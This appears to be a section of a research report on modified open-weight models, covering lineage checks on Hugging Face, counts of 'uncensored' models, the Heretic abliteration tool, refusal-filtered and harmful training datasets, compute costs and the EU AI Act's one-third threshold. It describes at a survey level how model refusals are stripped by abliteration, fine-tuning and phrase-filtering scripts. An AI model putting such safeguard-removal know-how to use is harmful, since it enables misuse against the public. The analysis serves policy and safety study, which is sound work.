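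A download of a quantized copy of a fine-tuned Llama can also be credited either to Meta or to the person who quantized it. Crediting the original developer shows whose models people depend on, but for a safeguard that a modifier may have weakened, it is more useful to credit the last modifier, because that shows whose files people run.

Repositories also vary in what they contain. A maker who quantizes one model at 13 levels of precision can publish 13 repositories or put all the files in one. The ten most downloaded repositories of all time include ones named "misc" and "dependencies", which are apparently not single models.

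Changes in labelling can also look like changes in behaviour. In May 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), reported 176,000 public GGUF models, 6 or 7 percent of the hub. About 9,200 new ones appeared each month in March and April, up from 5,100 a month in the preceding five months. However, The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories declaring the GGUF format grew by 464 percent between January and August.

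These figures can't measure the same thing. Delangue's numbers imply about 144,000 GGUF models at the start of the year. Growth of 464 percent would have added nearly 670,000, but the whole hub gained only 530,000 models of every kind. Many existing repositories were probably newly labeled with a format they already used. GGUF conversion did speed up in 2026, but the near-doubling of the monthly rate that Delangue reports is more believable than growth of 464 percent.

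### Checking declared parents

Family trees built from model tags can be incomplete or wrong. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a parent is optional and that the hub has no way to verify the answer. A maker may forget the tag or enter the wrong model, or a third party may re-upload a model without its history. Laufer and colleagues could count only declared relationships, so an untagged derivative looks like an original in their data.

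Tags are probably missing more often for some operations than for others. About 30 percent of derivatives have model cards labeled as automatically generated, and Laufer and colleagues found such cards only among fine-tunes and adapters. Training software presumably generates these cards. If it also records the parent model, then merges and quantized copies are tagged less often than fine-tunes and adapters, and are more common than the tag counts indicate.

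The weights provide an independent check on how models are related. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Suppose three models have just two weights each: (0.50, −0.20), (0.53, −0.21) and (0.56, −0.24). The first and second are about 0.03 apart, the second and third 0.04, and the first and third 0.07, so the second model belongs between the other two.

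Distance alone doesn't show which model came first. The line of descent could run from the first model to the third or the other way, or the second could be the parent of both. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that determines the direction using kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. MoTHer then looks for the directed tree with the smallest total distance.

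An auditor could use such a method to find untagged models that closely match a known one, or models that are suspiciously far from their declared parent. Merges don't fit into such a tree, and an adapter published alone is hard to place because its file doesn't contain the original weights.

Ogawa and colleagues developed a method for models whose weights the auditor can't see. It needs only the probability that each model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training answers, and later descendants inherit the increase. For a task τ, a candidate parent f and a model m, the method calculates:

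δ = average over the examples of (log-probability under m − log-probability under f)

Suppose a maker trains a model on medical questions and then trains the result on legal ones. The final model improves only on law compared with its true parent, but on both subjects compared with its grandparent. The method favours candidate parents over which the model improves on exactly one task, and then selects the tree that fits best overall.

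The method found the correct parent 74 percent of the time on 25 small trees that the researchers built, when they tested the models on the original training examples. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in a tree of seven models. The method assumes that the auditor has every model in the family and knows all the tasks, which is rarely true on a public hub. Because it gets about a quarter of parents wrong even under these conditions, it can flag doubtful tags for a person to examine but can't replace the tags.

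Deliberate deception is harder to detect than a missing tag. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who disguise a stolen model by removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it over several generations, and people who seek credit by falsely claiming that someone else's model descends from their own. The paper's test subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights from which the parent's training began. The result is a third model that represents what the child lost or changed. If the claimed relationship is real, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's. The test requires the parent's starting weights and a trusted authority to hold the evidence, so it suits an ownership dispute better than checking the tags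 of three million models.

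## Counts of uncensored models by method

A parent tag on Hugging Face can show that one model is a fine-tune of another, but no field records whether the maker removed the model's refusals. Anyone counting uncensored models has to infer this from names, descriptions and relationships to other models. Three studies have attempted a full count.

| Census | Period covered | Search method | Total | Compressed or repackaged |
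|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to 1 July 2025 | Labels spread through a graph of models and datasets | 11,598 models | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Up to 9 September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and model cards | 8,608 repositories | No separate count |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keywords and known makers, then sorting by a language model | 12,360 repositories | 8,164 |

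These totals differ mostly because the researchers searched in different ways and counted different things as uncensored. They don't show growth over time, and the second census, though later than the first, is about a quarter smaller.

### How each census found its models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* started from 17,104 text-generating models. Most of them came from searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The rest came from searches for well-known model names, a directory of uncensored models, and websites that appeared to use such models. Many model cards were too incomplete to show whether a model still had safeguards, but even a sparse card may list a parent model or a training dataset. One card didn't mention safeguards but listed a parent model that was already uncensored and a dataset known to contain harmful material.

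The researchers used these clues by drawing a graph, a network in which each point is a model or a dataset and each line records that one came from another. They turned each point's description and declared parents into a list of numbers. A neural network then combined every point's list with those of its neighbours:

h′(v) = sum over u of α(v,u) × W × h(u)

Here v is the model to classify, u runs over its neighbours and the model itself, and h(u) is the list of numbers for u. W is a learned matrix, and α(v,u) is a learned weight for how much u matters to v. The weights for each model add up to 1. A simplified example leaves out W and replaces each list with a single number, from 0 for no sign of being uncensored to 1 for a clear sign. A model with an empty card has 0, and its uncensored parent and harmful dataset each have 1. If the model gives itself a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4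 each, its new value is 0.8, and the network would probably label it uncensored.

The network learned from 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 with safeguards and 171 labelled datasets. It correctly classified 98.9 percent of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74 percent for keyword matching. Real classification is harder than this test, because the uncensored examples came from a directory or had an "uncensored" tag, and the others came from established organisations whose cards described safety training. A hobbyist's model with a vague description falls between these groups, and the test gives little evidence of how well the network classifies such models.

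*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a simpler method. Sokhansanj collected every repository whose name, tags or model card contained a keyword, and removed image generators, speech recognisers and other systems that don't write text. Some keywords, such as "decensor" and "abliterat", are quite specific, but others, including "unlock", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", can also describe a model whose maker never changed its refusals. Sokhansanj kept doubtful cases to avoid missing poorly labelled models.

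10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates, including some datasets. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30 percent as irrelevant and divided the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. The rejection rate suggests that unsorted keyword searches can overcount, although it can't be applied directly to Sokhansanj's count, which used a different list of words.

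### What counts as uncensored

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts any model without proper filters and ethical safeguards as "uncensored", including models that never had them, whereas the community uses the word only for models that somebody deliberately changed. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in the paper's data is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral AI released without any safety training. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on its list are unmodified releases by the organisations that trained them, Mistral AI and EleutherAI.

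The researchers sent harmful prompts to a sample of 84 models they had labelled uncensored, and concluded that all 84 were. But this check can't distinguish models that had their refusals removed from models that never learned to refuse, because both will answer harmful prompts.

The broad definition suits the study's purpose, which was to study crime. Someone who wants a model to write malware doesn't care whether it lost its refusals or never had any. EleutherAI's GPT-J, one of the earliest models in the census, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. But the definition makes the count less useful for studying how people modify models, because it includes models that nobody modified.

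Role-play models raise a similar problem. Sokhansanj's role-play keyword matches a model trained to play a detective in a text adventure, whether or not its maker changed what it refuses. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,446 models whose descriptions or tags advertised NSFW role-play, which an ordinary chat model would often refuse. Dropping the keyword would have removed many genuine cases along with the false ones.

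10a Labs comes closest to what the community means by "uncensored", because it counts a model as an original only if someone intentionally changed its safety behaviour. GPT-5 judged this from what the maker had written, so it could easily misclassify a model whose maker wrote nothing useful.

If somebody abliterated a model and other people published four quantized copies of it, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* would count five uncensored models, if they found them all. 10a Labs would count one original and four copies. The censuses are closer when the copies are left out. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* contains 2,168 models that somebody trained, fine-tuned or abliterated, and 10a Labs' monthly average implies about 1,960 originals up to October 2025. These totals are close partly by chance, since 10a Labs left out everything published before 2024 and *Consiglieres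 in the Shadow* left out everything after June 2025. Still, by late 2025 people had probably removed refusals from a model and published the result a low number of thousands of times.

### Methods in use by mid-2025

Only *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives a full breakdown by method. Two security specialists read the models' descriptions, tags and configuration files, and identified the method for 11,368 of the 11,598 models. They counted 8,647 as compressed, 1,620 as trained or fine-tuned, 744 as merged and 548 as abliterated.

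Compressed models make up three quarters of the total, but nearly all of them are quantized copies of models that were already uncensored, so they reveal little about how refusals are removed. Of the 2,912 other models, about 56 percent were trained or fine-tuned, 26 percent merged and 19 percent abliterated. Most merges also inherit their lack of refusals from a parent model. Without merges, training and fine-tuning account for three quarters of the remaining models and abliteration for one quarter.

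The four categories add up to 11,559, which is 191 more than the number of models with a known method. Some models therefore seem to appear in two categories, which would happen if someone abliterated a model and quantized it before publishing. The overlap is too small to change the order of the categories. Even if all 191 extra entries were fine-tunes, fine-tunes would still make up more than half of the uncompressed models.

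Of the 562 models with a stated training method, 523 were made with LoRA or another parameter-efficient fine-tuning technique. Another 27 were made with full fine-tuning, and the makers of the remaining 12 described the method only as "training". SLERP was the most common method for merging models.

These figures cover everything published since 2022, so abliteration's share of new models must have been higher than its share of the total. People had been fine-tuning models to remove refusals since at least 2023, but the research behind abliteration appeared in 2024. By July 2025, little more than a year later, abliteration accounted for a quarter of the models whose refusals somebody had removed directly.

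The overall number of uncensored models was also growing. People published 42 in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, by the broad definition in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which includes quantized copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that growth tended to speed up after releases of popular original models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral's first models. Growth slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj attributed to fewer notable releases.

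### How Heretic changed the rate of production

Heretic, a free program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates abliteration. It needs a single instruction from the user, whereas previously a person had to carry out each step with their own or borrowed code. Public scripts were already available. Months before Heretic existed, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 180 abliterated models whose descriptions credited one of six such scripts. 10a Labs therefore overstates the change when it writes that removing refusals had required working knowledge of a model's internals until Heretic. But a person still had to understand a script well enough to adapt it to a new model.

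According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. They used Heretic for none of the originals published in October 2025, 132 (55.5 percent) of those published in November, and 54 percent of those published in early 2026.

Heretic probably caused much, but perhaps not all, of this increase. The November figures imply that about 106 originals were made by other means, close to the earlier average of 89, so in its first month Heretic added to existing production rather than replacing it. Later months are harder to interpret. Subtracting November from the total leaves nearly 390 originals a month from December to early March. If Heretic's share in December was similar to its share in early 2026, about 180 of these each month had no recorded connection with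 Heretic, roughly twice the earlier average for all methods combined.

There are several possible reasons. New base models may have encouraged people to make uncensored versions by every method, as Sokhansanj's earlier pattern would suggest. Some makers may have used Heretic without mentioning it. The baseline of 89 is also an average over almost two years of growing output, so the rate just before Heretic may have been higher.

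10a Labs also credits Heretic with increasing the number of accounts that produce uncensored models from about 640 to more than 1,055. Its other figures make this doubtful. Heretic produced about 820 of the roughly 1,500 originals published since November, and its users made an average of 4.6 models each. If that average counts only their Heretic models, the tool had about 180 users, fewer than half of the more than 400 new accounts. The rest must have used another method or not recorded which one they used.

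There is better evidence that Heretic leads people to make more than one model. Of its users, 48.7 percent published only one uncensored model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning methods, even though Heretic users had only a few months to publish a second and some fine-tuners had more than two years. Fine-tuning requires suitable data and another training run for each new model, while Heretic users can repeat the same procedure. One account used it to uncensor models from 72 families of base models in 79 days.

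An account that runs Heretic on every new release can add dozens of originals to the count that few people ever use. The rise from 89 to 338 a month shows that producing uncensored models became much easier, but not that demand for them rose fourfold.

### Sizes, formats and model families

Most uncensored models are small enough to run at home. The most common size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories and smaller peaks near 3 and 13 billion. A good gaming graphics card can hold an 8-billion-parameter model even at 16 bits per weight. 10a Labs found that 41 percent of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

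Home use is a likely explanation for these sizes, but modifiers also depend on what developers release, which includes many models of about 8 billion parameters. Neither census compares the sizes of uncensored models with those of chat models in general. Modifiers also uncensor larger models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, two of the leading Chinese open-weight models.

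File formats are stronger evidence of home use. At least 4,609 of the repositories Sokhansanj studied, or 53.5 percent, contained GGUF files. In Delangue's figures for May 2026, GGUF models made up only 6 or 7 percent of the whole hub. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the hub also contains image classifiers and many other systems that people rarely convert to GGUF, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

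People have also changed which base models they modify. Llama was still the largest source in Sokhansanj's data, with 4,386 repositories, about half of the total. But Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 16.6 percent of uncensored repositories before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterwards, and Google's Gemma rose from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent.

Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove because its specialised training for reasoning may embed them more deeply. The counts can't establish this, because Phi may have become less popular with people who modify models for any purpose. Testing the idea would require applying the same methods to Phi and to other models of similar size.

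10a Labs found a similar shift towards Chinese models. In the first quarter of 2024, 1 percent of new repositories of known origin came from Chinese models. That share reached 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and then varied between 43 and 51 percent. Over the whole period, 38 percent of uncensored repositories came from Chinese models and 57 percent from Western ones. Qwen made up 80 percent of the Chinese group and Llama 52 percent of the Western group, so each accounted for roughly 30 percent of the total.

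The quarterly figures include repackaged copies, merges and datasets as well as originals, so a single account that quantizes many Qwen models could raise the Chinese share without anyone removing refusals from more Chinese models. However, the change is too large for this to explain all of it, and it also appears in Sokhansanj's data.

The use of Chinese base models for uncensored models probably reflects their availability and popularity more than any preference for Chinese models. The most prolific maker of uncensored Chinese models took 61 percent of its base models from Chinese developers, but two other leading makers took 83 and 69 percent of theirs from Western developers. Qwen also has more derivatives than any other model family across the hub. People who remove refusals seem to choose base models much as other people who modify models do.

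These percentages make family labels look more exact than they are. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2,820 of the 5,294 models with a configuration file used the Llama architecture. Other developers have trained their own models using this design, so some of the 2,820 may have no connection with Meta's weights.

### Later counts and why totals disagree

Since the censuses, several people have published counts based on searching Hugging Face for particular labels. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a paper from the security company Alice, reports more than 4,800 models tagged "abliterated" in March 2026. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives a figure of over 6,000 abliterated models by May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports that in July more than 6,500 models had the tag "abliterated",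 "uncensored" or "heretic".

The number of abliterated models has grown about tenfold since 2024, too much to be explained by differences in search method. The hub as a whole grew roughly fourfold between June 2024 and July 2026. Comparisons over shorter periods are unreliable because searching model names gives different results from searching tags, and the counts may have used different methods. The July figure is barely larger than the May figure, even though it covers three labels and the May figure covers only one. Subtracting one count from another would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of how many models people add each month.

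All three figures are also far below the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs had found by early March. This is partly because a count by tag misses models with other labels, such as "unfiltered", and copies whose makers didn't carry the tag over. Later searches also miss deleted models, such as the 936 repackaged copies in an account that disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data.

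Changing vocabulary also makes it harder to track the numbers over time. Nobody in early 2025 would have searched for "heretic", because the tool of that name didn't exist, and a model with only that label would not match any of the keywords that Sokhansanj lists. A fixed keyword list will miss more models each year, but if researchers update the list, some of the growth they find will come from the better search.

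The number of uncensored models therefore depends on what is counted. By early 2026, a person could find and download at least several thousand uncensored model files, and probably more than ten thousand, including repackaged copies. The best available figure for how many times somebody removed a model's refusals and published the result is 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals, though nobody has measured how often its classifier was wrong.

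### The move from fine-tuning to direct editing

The counts are more consistent on methods than on totals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one in mid-2025. By early 2026, a single abliteration tool accounted for more than half of new originals. WYSU reports that NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium led from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those uncensored by any other method.

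Based on figures from 10a Labs, roughly 41 percent at least of all originals since January 2024 were abliterated. This includes an estimated 820 Heretic models, about 24 percent of the 3,471 originals, and another 17 percent abliterated with a tool that their makers didn't name. It doesn't include any models abliterated with other named tools. The comparable share in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, leaving out merges and compressed models, was 25 percent.

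These counts are imprecise because nothing on the model's page indicates the technique for 21 percent of the originals. If all of those were fine-tunes, abliteration's lead in recent months would be smaller than it appears, and if most were abliterated, it would be larger. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because a maker who labels a model "abliterated" has also recorded the technique, while "uncensored" describes only the result. Counts based on labels therefore probably miss a larger share of fine-tunes than of abliterated models and somewhat overstate the move to abliteration.

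*Uncensored AI in the Wild* has no breakdown by method, so it can't establish why growth accelerated after Heretic appeared. But its figures show that growth was slowing shortly before then, which rules out the explanation that Heretic merely coincided with an acceleration already under way.

Merging's share seems to have fallen as well. Merges were about 26 percent of the uncompressed models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* but 14 percent of the originals and merges in 10a Labs' data. The two studies classified models differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. However, merging's share of downloads across the whole hub also fell after 2023.

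These counts don't show that people have stopped fine-tuning models to remove refusals. Heretic's share of new originals stayed near 54 percent while total output rose, so the number of models made in other ways rose too. Some makers also edit a model's weights directly and fine-tune the same model. Several of the most compliant of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested had been abliterated and then fine-tuned further. A census that assigns each model one method puts such a model in a single category, even though its maker used both methods.

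## Data, tools and compute that modifiers report

The best evidence of what modifying a model requires comes from makers' model cards, configuration files and technical reports, but most makers write little. Of the 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted, makers named datasets for 637 (39 percent), stated the type of training for 562 (35 percent) and named software for 451 (28 percent).

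### Refusal-filtered and harmful datasets

The makers of the 637 models list 719 different datasets, nearly all of them on Hugging Face. They reuse one another's data heavily. The average dataset went into about five models, and the most popular, from which its creators had removed refusals and similar content, went into 87. Makers combined several datasets in 279 models, and one model used 47, on subjects that included programming, medicine and erotic role-play.

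To find out which data could produce an uncensored model, the researchers ran their graph classifier on a wider set of 1,309 datasets linked to the models they studied. It labelled 161 as refusal-filtered and 398 as harmful. By these labels, 183 models came from refusal-filtered data and 454 from harmful data. The classifier was right about 91 percent of the time on hand-labelled datasets, so about 9 percent of these labels may be wrong.

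A refusal-filtered dataset usually starts as an ordinary collection of conversations. The makers of 36 such datasets wrote that they had removed refusals and moral caveats from existing data, and another 53 combine already filtered datasets. The remaining 72 have no stated origin. The researchers also found eight filtering scripts that the makers of 12 datasets had used. Each script searches for stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and deletes any conversation that contains one.

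This kind of filtering misses refusals phrased in unusual words, and it can delete harmless conversations, such as one about a hospital's ethical guidelines. But it takes almost no compute to run.

The scripts contained 227 phrases in all, and the researchers used the same list to judge whether models had refused their test prompts. A model trained on conversations without those phrases is unlikely to produce them. If it refuses in different words, the test counts the refusal as an answer, so models trained on filtered data may look more compliant than they are.

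Harmful datasets have more varied origins. Of the 398 datasets, 55 consist of text generated by language models, 28 of material scraped from Reddit, role-play forums and chatbot services, and 28 of combinations or subsets of earlier harmful datasets. The origin of at least 287 is unknown.

The makers of 11 machine-written datasets said an uncensored model wrote them. People can therefore use one uncensored model to generate training data for the next, instead of collecting harmful material by hand. This data can transfer knowledge to another model, even one whose developer had filtered that knowledge out, but it can't supply knowledge that the first model lacked.

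More than twice as many models are listed under harmful data as under filtered data, but the real difference is probably smaller. The census used datasets as clues to look for uncensored models, so a model whose card listed a harmful dataset was easy to find. Refusal-filtered data look ordinary, so a model trained on them is hard to spot unless its maker mentions the filtering. Each of the 637 models also has only one label, although many were trained on several datasets, so some in the harmful group may have learned mostly from ordinary conversations.

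### Training methods and software

Of the models with a stated type of training, 93 percent use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, mostly LoRA (358 models) or QLoRA (134).

The 93 percent figure is uncertain because 1,058 fine-tuned models have no stated type. If all of those were full fine-tunes, the parameter-efficient share would be 32 percent, and if none were, it would be 98 percent. The true share is probably nearer the top of this range, because full fine-tuning needs so much memory. It may still be below 93 percent, because LoRA is easier to report than full fine-tuning. LoRA software saves the adapter with a file that records the settings, whereas a fully fine-tuned model looks much like any other set of weights.

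Makers did this work with general-purpose software. The tools they named include Unsloth, Axolotl, LLaMA-Factory, Megatron-LLM and PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and related methods. Hugging Face also offers AutoTrain, a service for training on its platform with models and datasets already hosted there. None of these tools is designed to remove refusals. Someone teaching a model Welsh would use the same tools with different data, so a developer or hub could not restrict them without affecting ordinary users.

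Merging is similar. The makers of 583 of the 744 merged models (78 percent) named their software. For 538 of those models it was MergeKit, which people also use to merge models for other reasons. The disclosure rate is far higher than for fine-tuning, probably because merging software can write the description automatically.

Of the 8,644 quantized models, 5,595 use "K-quant" formats, which llama.cpp can run on an ordinary processor, and 1,754 use EXL2, a format for graphics cards. This is further evidence that many of the intended users run these models at home.

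Some projects are very small. One developer used LoRA to fine-tune a 410-million-parameter model on Adolf Hitler's speeches, books and letters for an application that imitates him. The model's weights, at 16 bits each, take up less than a gigabyte, so the training would fit on an ordinary gaming laptop. The data were historical documents and included no harmful requests or filtered conversations.

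### How Nous Research made Hermes

Nous Research, a group that publishes open-weight models, documents its work in much more detail than most modifiers. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes how the group fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters and an Alibaba Qwen3 model with 14 billion. It calls the results "neutrally-aligned" general-purpose models. Most of the effort went into reasoning and following instructions, so Hermes 4 illustrates what a large community fine-tune requires rather than what is needed to remove refusals.

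The dataset contains about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens (words or word fragments). Most of it is new text from other language models. A typical example without a long chain of reasoning came about as follows:

1. A program picked a passage from a large collection of web pages, after discarding passages that closely resembled others and ones that a language model judged incomplete or badly formed.
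2. A model rewrote the passage as another kind of text. A Wikipedia article might become a rap song.
3. A model wrote a task based on the new text, such as an analysis of the song's rhetoric or a programming problem inspired by it.
4. Another model answered the task, and a judge model with different weights graded the answer. Failed answers went back for revision, and the program discarded any that still failed after a set number of attempts.

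For tasks with checkable solutions, the group generated many attempts and kept those that passed one of roughly a thousand automatic checks. The 3.5 million reasoning examples were, on average, five times as long as the other examples.

Training took 9,000 steps, each covering 384 sequences of 16,384 tokens. That is about 56 billion tokens in total, or three passes through the data. The group had 192 Nvidia B200 graphics cards. The largest model took 71,616 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics card working for an hour), or about 16 days with all 192 cards in use. The 70-billion-parameter model took 12,864 GPU-hours and the smallest took 4,454.

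After the main training, the smallest model failed to answer 60 percent of the problems in a programming benchmark because it filled its context window with reasoning. Teknium and colleagues fixed this with a second round of training on examples in which the reasoning stops at 30,000 tokens. The failure rate fell to 0.1 percent and the benchmark score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. The group had 192 data-centre cards and used a version of TorchTitan, a library for large clusters, for the main training, but it used Axolotl, a library that hobbyists also use, for the second round.

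The previous generation, Hermes 3, took far less compute to train. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 147 GPU-hours for the model with 8 billion parameters, 648 for 70 billion and 2,086 for 405 billion. A year later, Hermes 4 started from the same Llama 3.1 originals as the two larger models but took 20 times as many hours at 70 billion parameters and 34 times as many at 405 billion. The amount of calculation grew even more, because the B200 is faster than the cards available in mid-2024. The compute a modifier needs therefore depends much more on how much they want the model to learn than on the model's size.

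### Companies that build on open weights

Some companies now use more computing power on an open-weight model than its developer did. Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose it by comparing candidate models' programming knowledge, running cost and ability to predict Cursor's own code.

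Cursor first continued the model's general training on a large body of text, mostly code. It spent most of this stage on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, then extended them to up to 256,000 so the model could handle large projects. It finished the stage with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts and needs no written answers. Composer 2 attempted each task several times in a copy of the Cursor environment, where it could edit files and run commands. The training program scored the attempts and compared each with the average for that task. In simplified form, the size of the correction is:

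advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. The two successes have an advantage of +0.5 and the two failures have −0.5, so the program makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. Cursor updated all the weights this way and used each task only once.

Besides graphics cards, this method needs a separate virtual machine with a working software project for every attempt. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these virtual machines on each of several clusters. The training job ran on graphics cards in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

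Composer 2 scored much higher than Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's internal benchmark, 61.3 compared with 36.0. The tasks in that benchmark come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, the kind of work for which Cursor trained the model. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with Moonshot's figures of 50.8 and 73.0 for Kimi.

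Cursor has reported its compute as a share of each model's total. In a post that Dataconomy reproduced, Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Composer 2.5 starts from the same weights, and Cursor's *Composer* page lists the company's share as 85 percent, or about 5.7 times Moonshot's compute (85 ÷ 15).

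Converting these proportions to GPU-hours requires an assumption about Kimi. A common approximation for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, it used between 2.9 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2 would be three times that, or roughly 9 × 10²⁴ to 17 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, the largest Hermes 4 model took 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP over 71,616 GPU-hours, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, Cursor's share would have taken between 4.5 and 9 million GPU-hours.

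This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the cards less efficiently and would add hours, while Cursor's newer cards and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce them.

### What each kind of modification costs

The table compares these cases with direct edits and a hobbyist's LoRA run. The costs are based on an assumed rental price of 2 to 5 dollars an hour for a data-centre graphics card, and exclude salaries, failed runs and the generation of training data.

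| Modification | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit in a single pass, 7 to 14 billion parameters | 0.03 (two minutes) | Under $0.20 |
| Direct edit with an automated search for the best version | 0.5 to 1.8 | $1 to $9 |
| Hobby LoRA run, 8 billion parameters (estimate) | 0.7 | $1 to $4 |
| Hermes 3, 8 billion parameters | 147 | $300 to $700 |
| Hermes 3, 405 billion parameters | 2,086 | $4,000 to $10,000 |
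| Hermes 4, 14 billion parameters | 4,454 | $9,000 to $22,000 |
| Hermes 4, 70 billion parameters | 12,864 | $26,000 to $64,000 |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 71,616 | $140,000 to $360,000 |
| Composer 2 (estimate) | 4.5 to 9 million | $9 million to $45 million |

The times for direct edits come from Young. The slower tool, Heretic, repeatedly edits the model in slightly different ways and searches for the version that refuses least while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Its users accept the extra machine time for convenience, and a run still costs only a few dollars.

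The LoRA figure is an estimate from the Hermes 4 data. The 14-billion-parameter model processed about 12.6 million tokens per GPU-hour. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model should process about 22 million. A hobbyist who trains on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, three times over, processes 15 million tokens. This takes about 40 minutes on a B200, or about seven hours on a home graphics card that is a tenth as fast. LoRA could shorten these times because it skips some of the calculation that full fine-tuning requires, but a home set-up is likely to waste more of its capacity.

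Removing refusals therefore takes the least compute of these modifications. The largest Hermes 4 run took about two million times as many GPU-hours as a two-minute edit. People who spend thousands of dollars or more are mostly paying for new abilities, such as longer reasoning or better code. A safeguard that raised the cost of removing refusals from two dollars to two hundred might stop people who want to uncensor dozens of models, but a hobbyist could still afford to do it once.

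### The European Commission's one-third threshold

European law has had to decide when a modification is large enough to count as making a new model. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets these duties. A modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission uses training compute:

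compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered a modest fine-tune of a very large model but missed a drastic change to a small one.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights doesn't change the number of parameters, so the test becomes a comparison of training tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Hermes 4 used 56 billion, about one-ninetieth of that. The hobbyist with 15 million tokens used less than 1/300,000 of it, and abliteration involves no training.

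Cursor's compute is far above the threshold. Three times the original compute is nine times the threshold, and Composer 2.5 used 5.7 times the original, or about 17 times the threshold.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The lower limit can be much stricter than the main rule. The 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is 70 percent of the lower limit but well under one percent of the original's compute. The fixed limits apply only when the original's developer reveals too little for an estimate, but such developers are common.

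The European Commission expected few modifications to qualify. It described the criterion as mainly forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed during drafting that no existing modification would reach the threshold for systemic-risk models, a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Composer 2 probably exceeded that amount less than a year after the final guidelines appeared. It would have exceeded it if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 6 trillion tokens.

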